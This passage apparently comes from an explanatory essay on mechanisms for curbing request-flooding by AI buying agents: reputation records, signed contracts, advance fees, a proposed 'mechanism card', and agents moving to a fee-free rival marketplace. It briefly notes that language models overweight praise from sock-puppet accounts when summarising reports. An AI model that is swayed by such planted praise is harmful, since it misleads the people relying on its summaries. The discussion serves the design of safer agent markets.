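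A user with several accounts can make them praise each other. Reid and colleagues warn that language models also give too much weight to praise when summarising what others report. They knew of no reputation system in use that dealt with both problems.

A contract could limit each agent to five requests per purchase, with a $10 penalty for breaking the limit. It fails first because it doesn't bind buyers who refuse to sign, and they can keep flooding sellers with requests. The contract could be written to take effect only if everyone signs, so that nobody gains by refusing while others limit their requests. But then one careless refusal would block it. If each of the 100 buyers independently has a 99% chance of signing, all of them sign only 37% of the time. The marketplace could make signing a condition of entry, but the contract would then be a rule that the marketplace imposes.

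Contracts did much better than reputation in *CoopEval*, but its agents couldn't leave or register again. For this marketplace, a flat fee paid in advance looks like the best choice because it depends least on identity.

Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card", similar to the model cards that AI companies publish, to help designers make such choices. A card would list the infrastructure a mechanism requires and its theoretical guarantees, describe the version that researchers tested, and give its performance and any safety failures. The card for a reputation record could include a warning that the record works only if accounts are hard to replace. To support this claim, researchers would have to test the record on agents that can change their names.

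### Leaving for a laxer marketplace

Now suppose a rival marketplace opens and charges nothing for requests. Whether this defeats the fee depends on the sellers.

If the rival has its own sellers, the flood delays only the buyers who move there. The first buyer to move gains the full $4, but each further arrival costs the others there 10 cents. With the figures above, moving stops being worthwhile once 43 of the 100 buyers have left. The other 57 do better by staying and paying 25 cents per purchase for quick replies.

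If the same sellers serve both marketplaces, requests from the rival marketplace delay everybody's replies. A buyer who stays in the marketplace with the fee must still pay it but gets no protection from these delays, so every buyer gains by leaving. Once they have all left, each is $5.90 worse off per purchase than if everyone had shown restraint without a fee.

The sellers could prevent this by charging the same fee for requests from either marketplace, but they would then lose business, like the hotel sites that lose bookings when they alone limit agents. A state could require every marketplace in the country to charge the fee, but agents could send their requests through a marketplace abroad.
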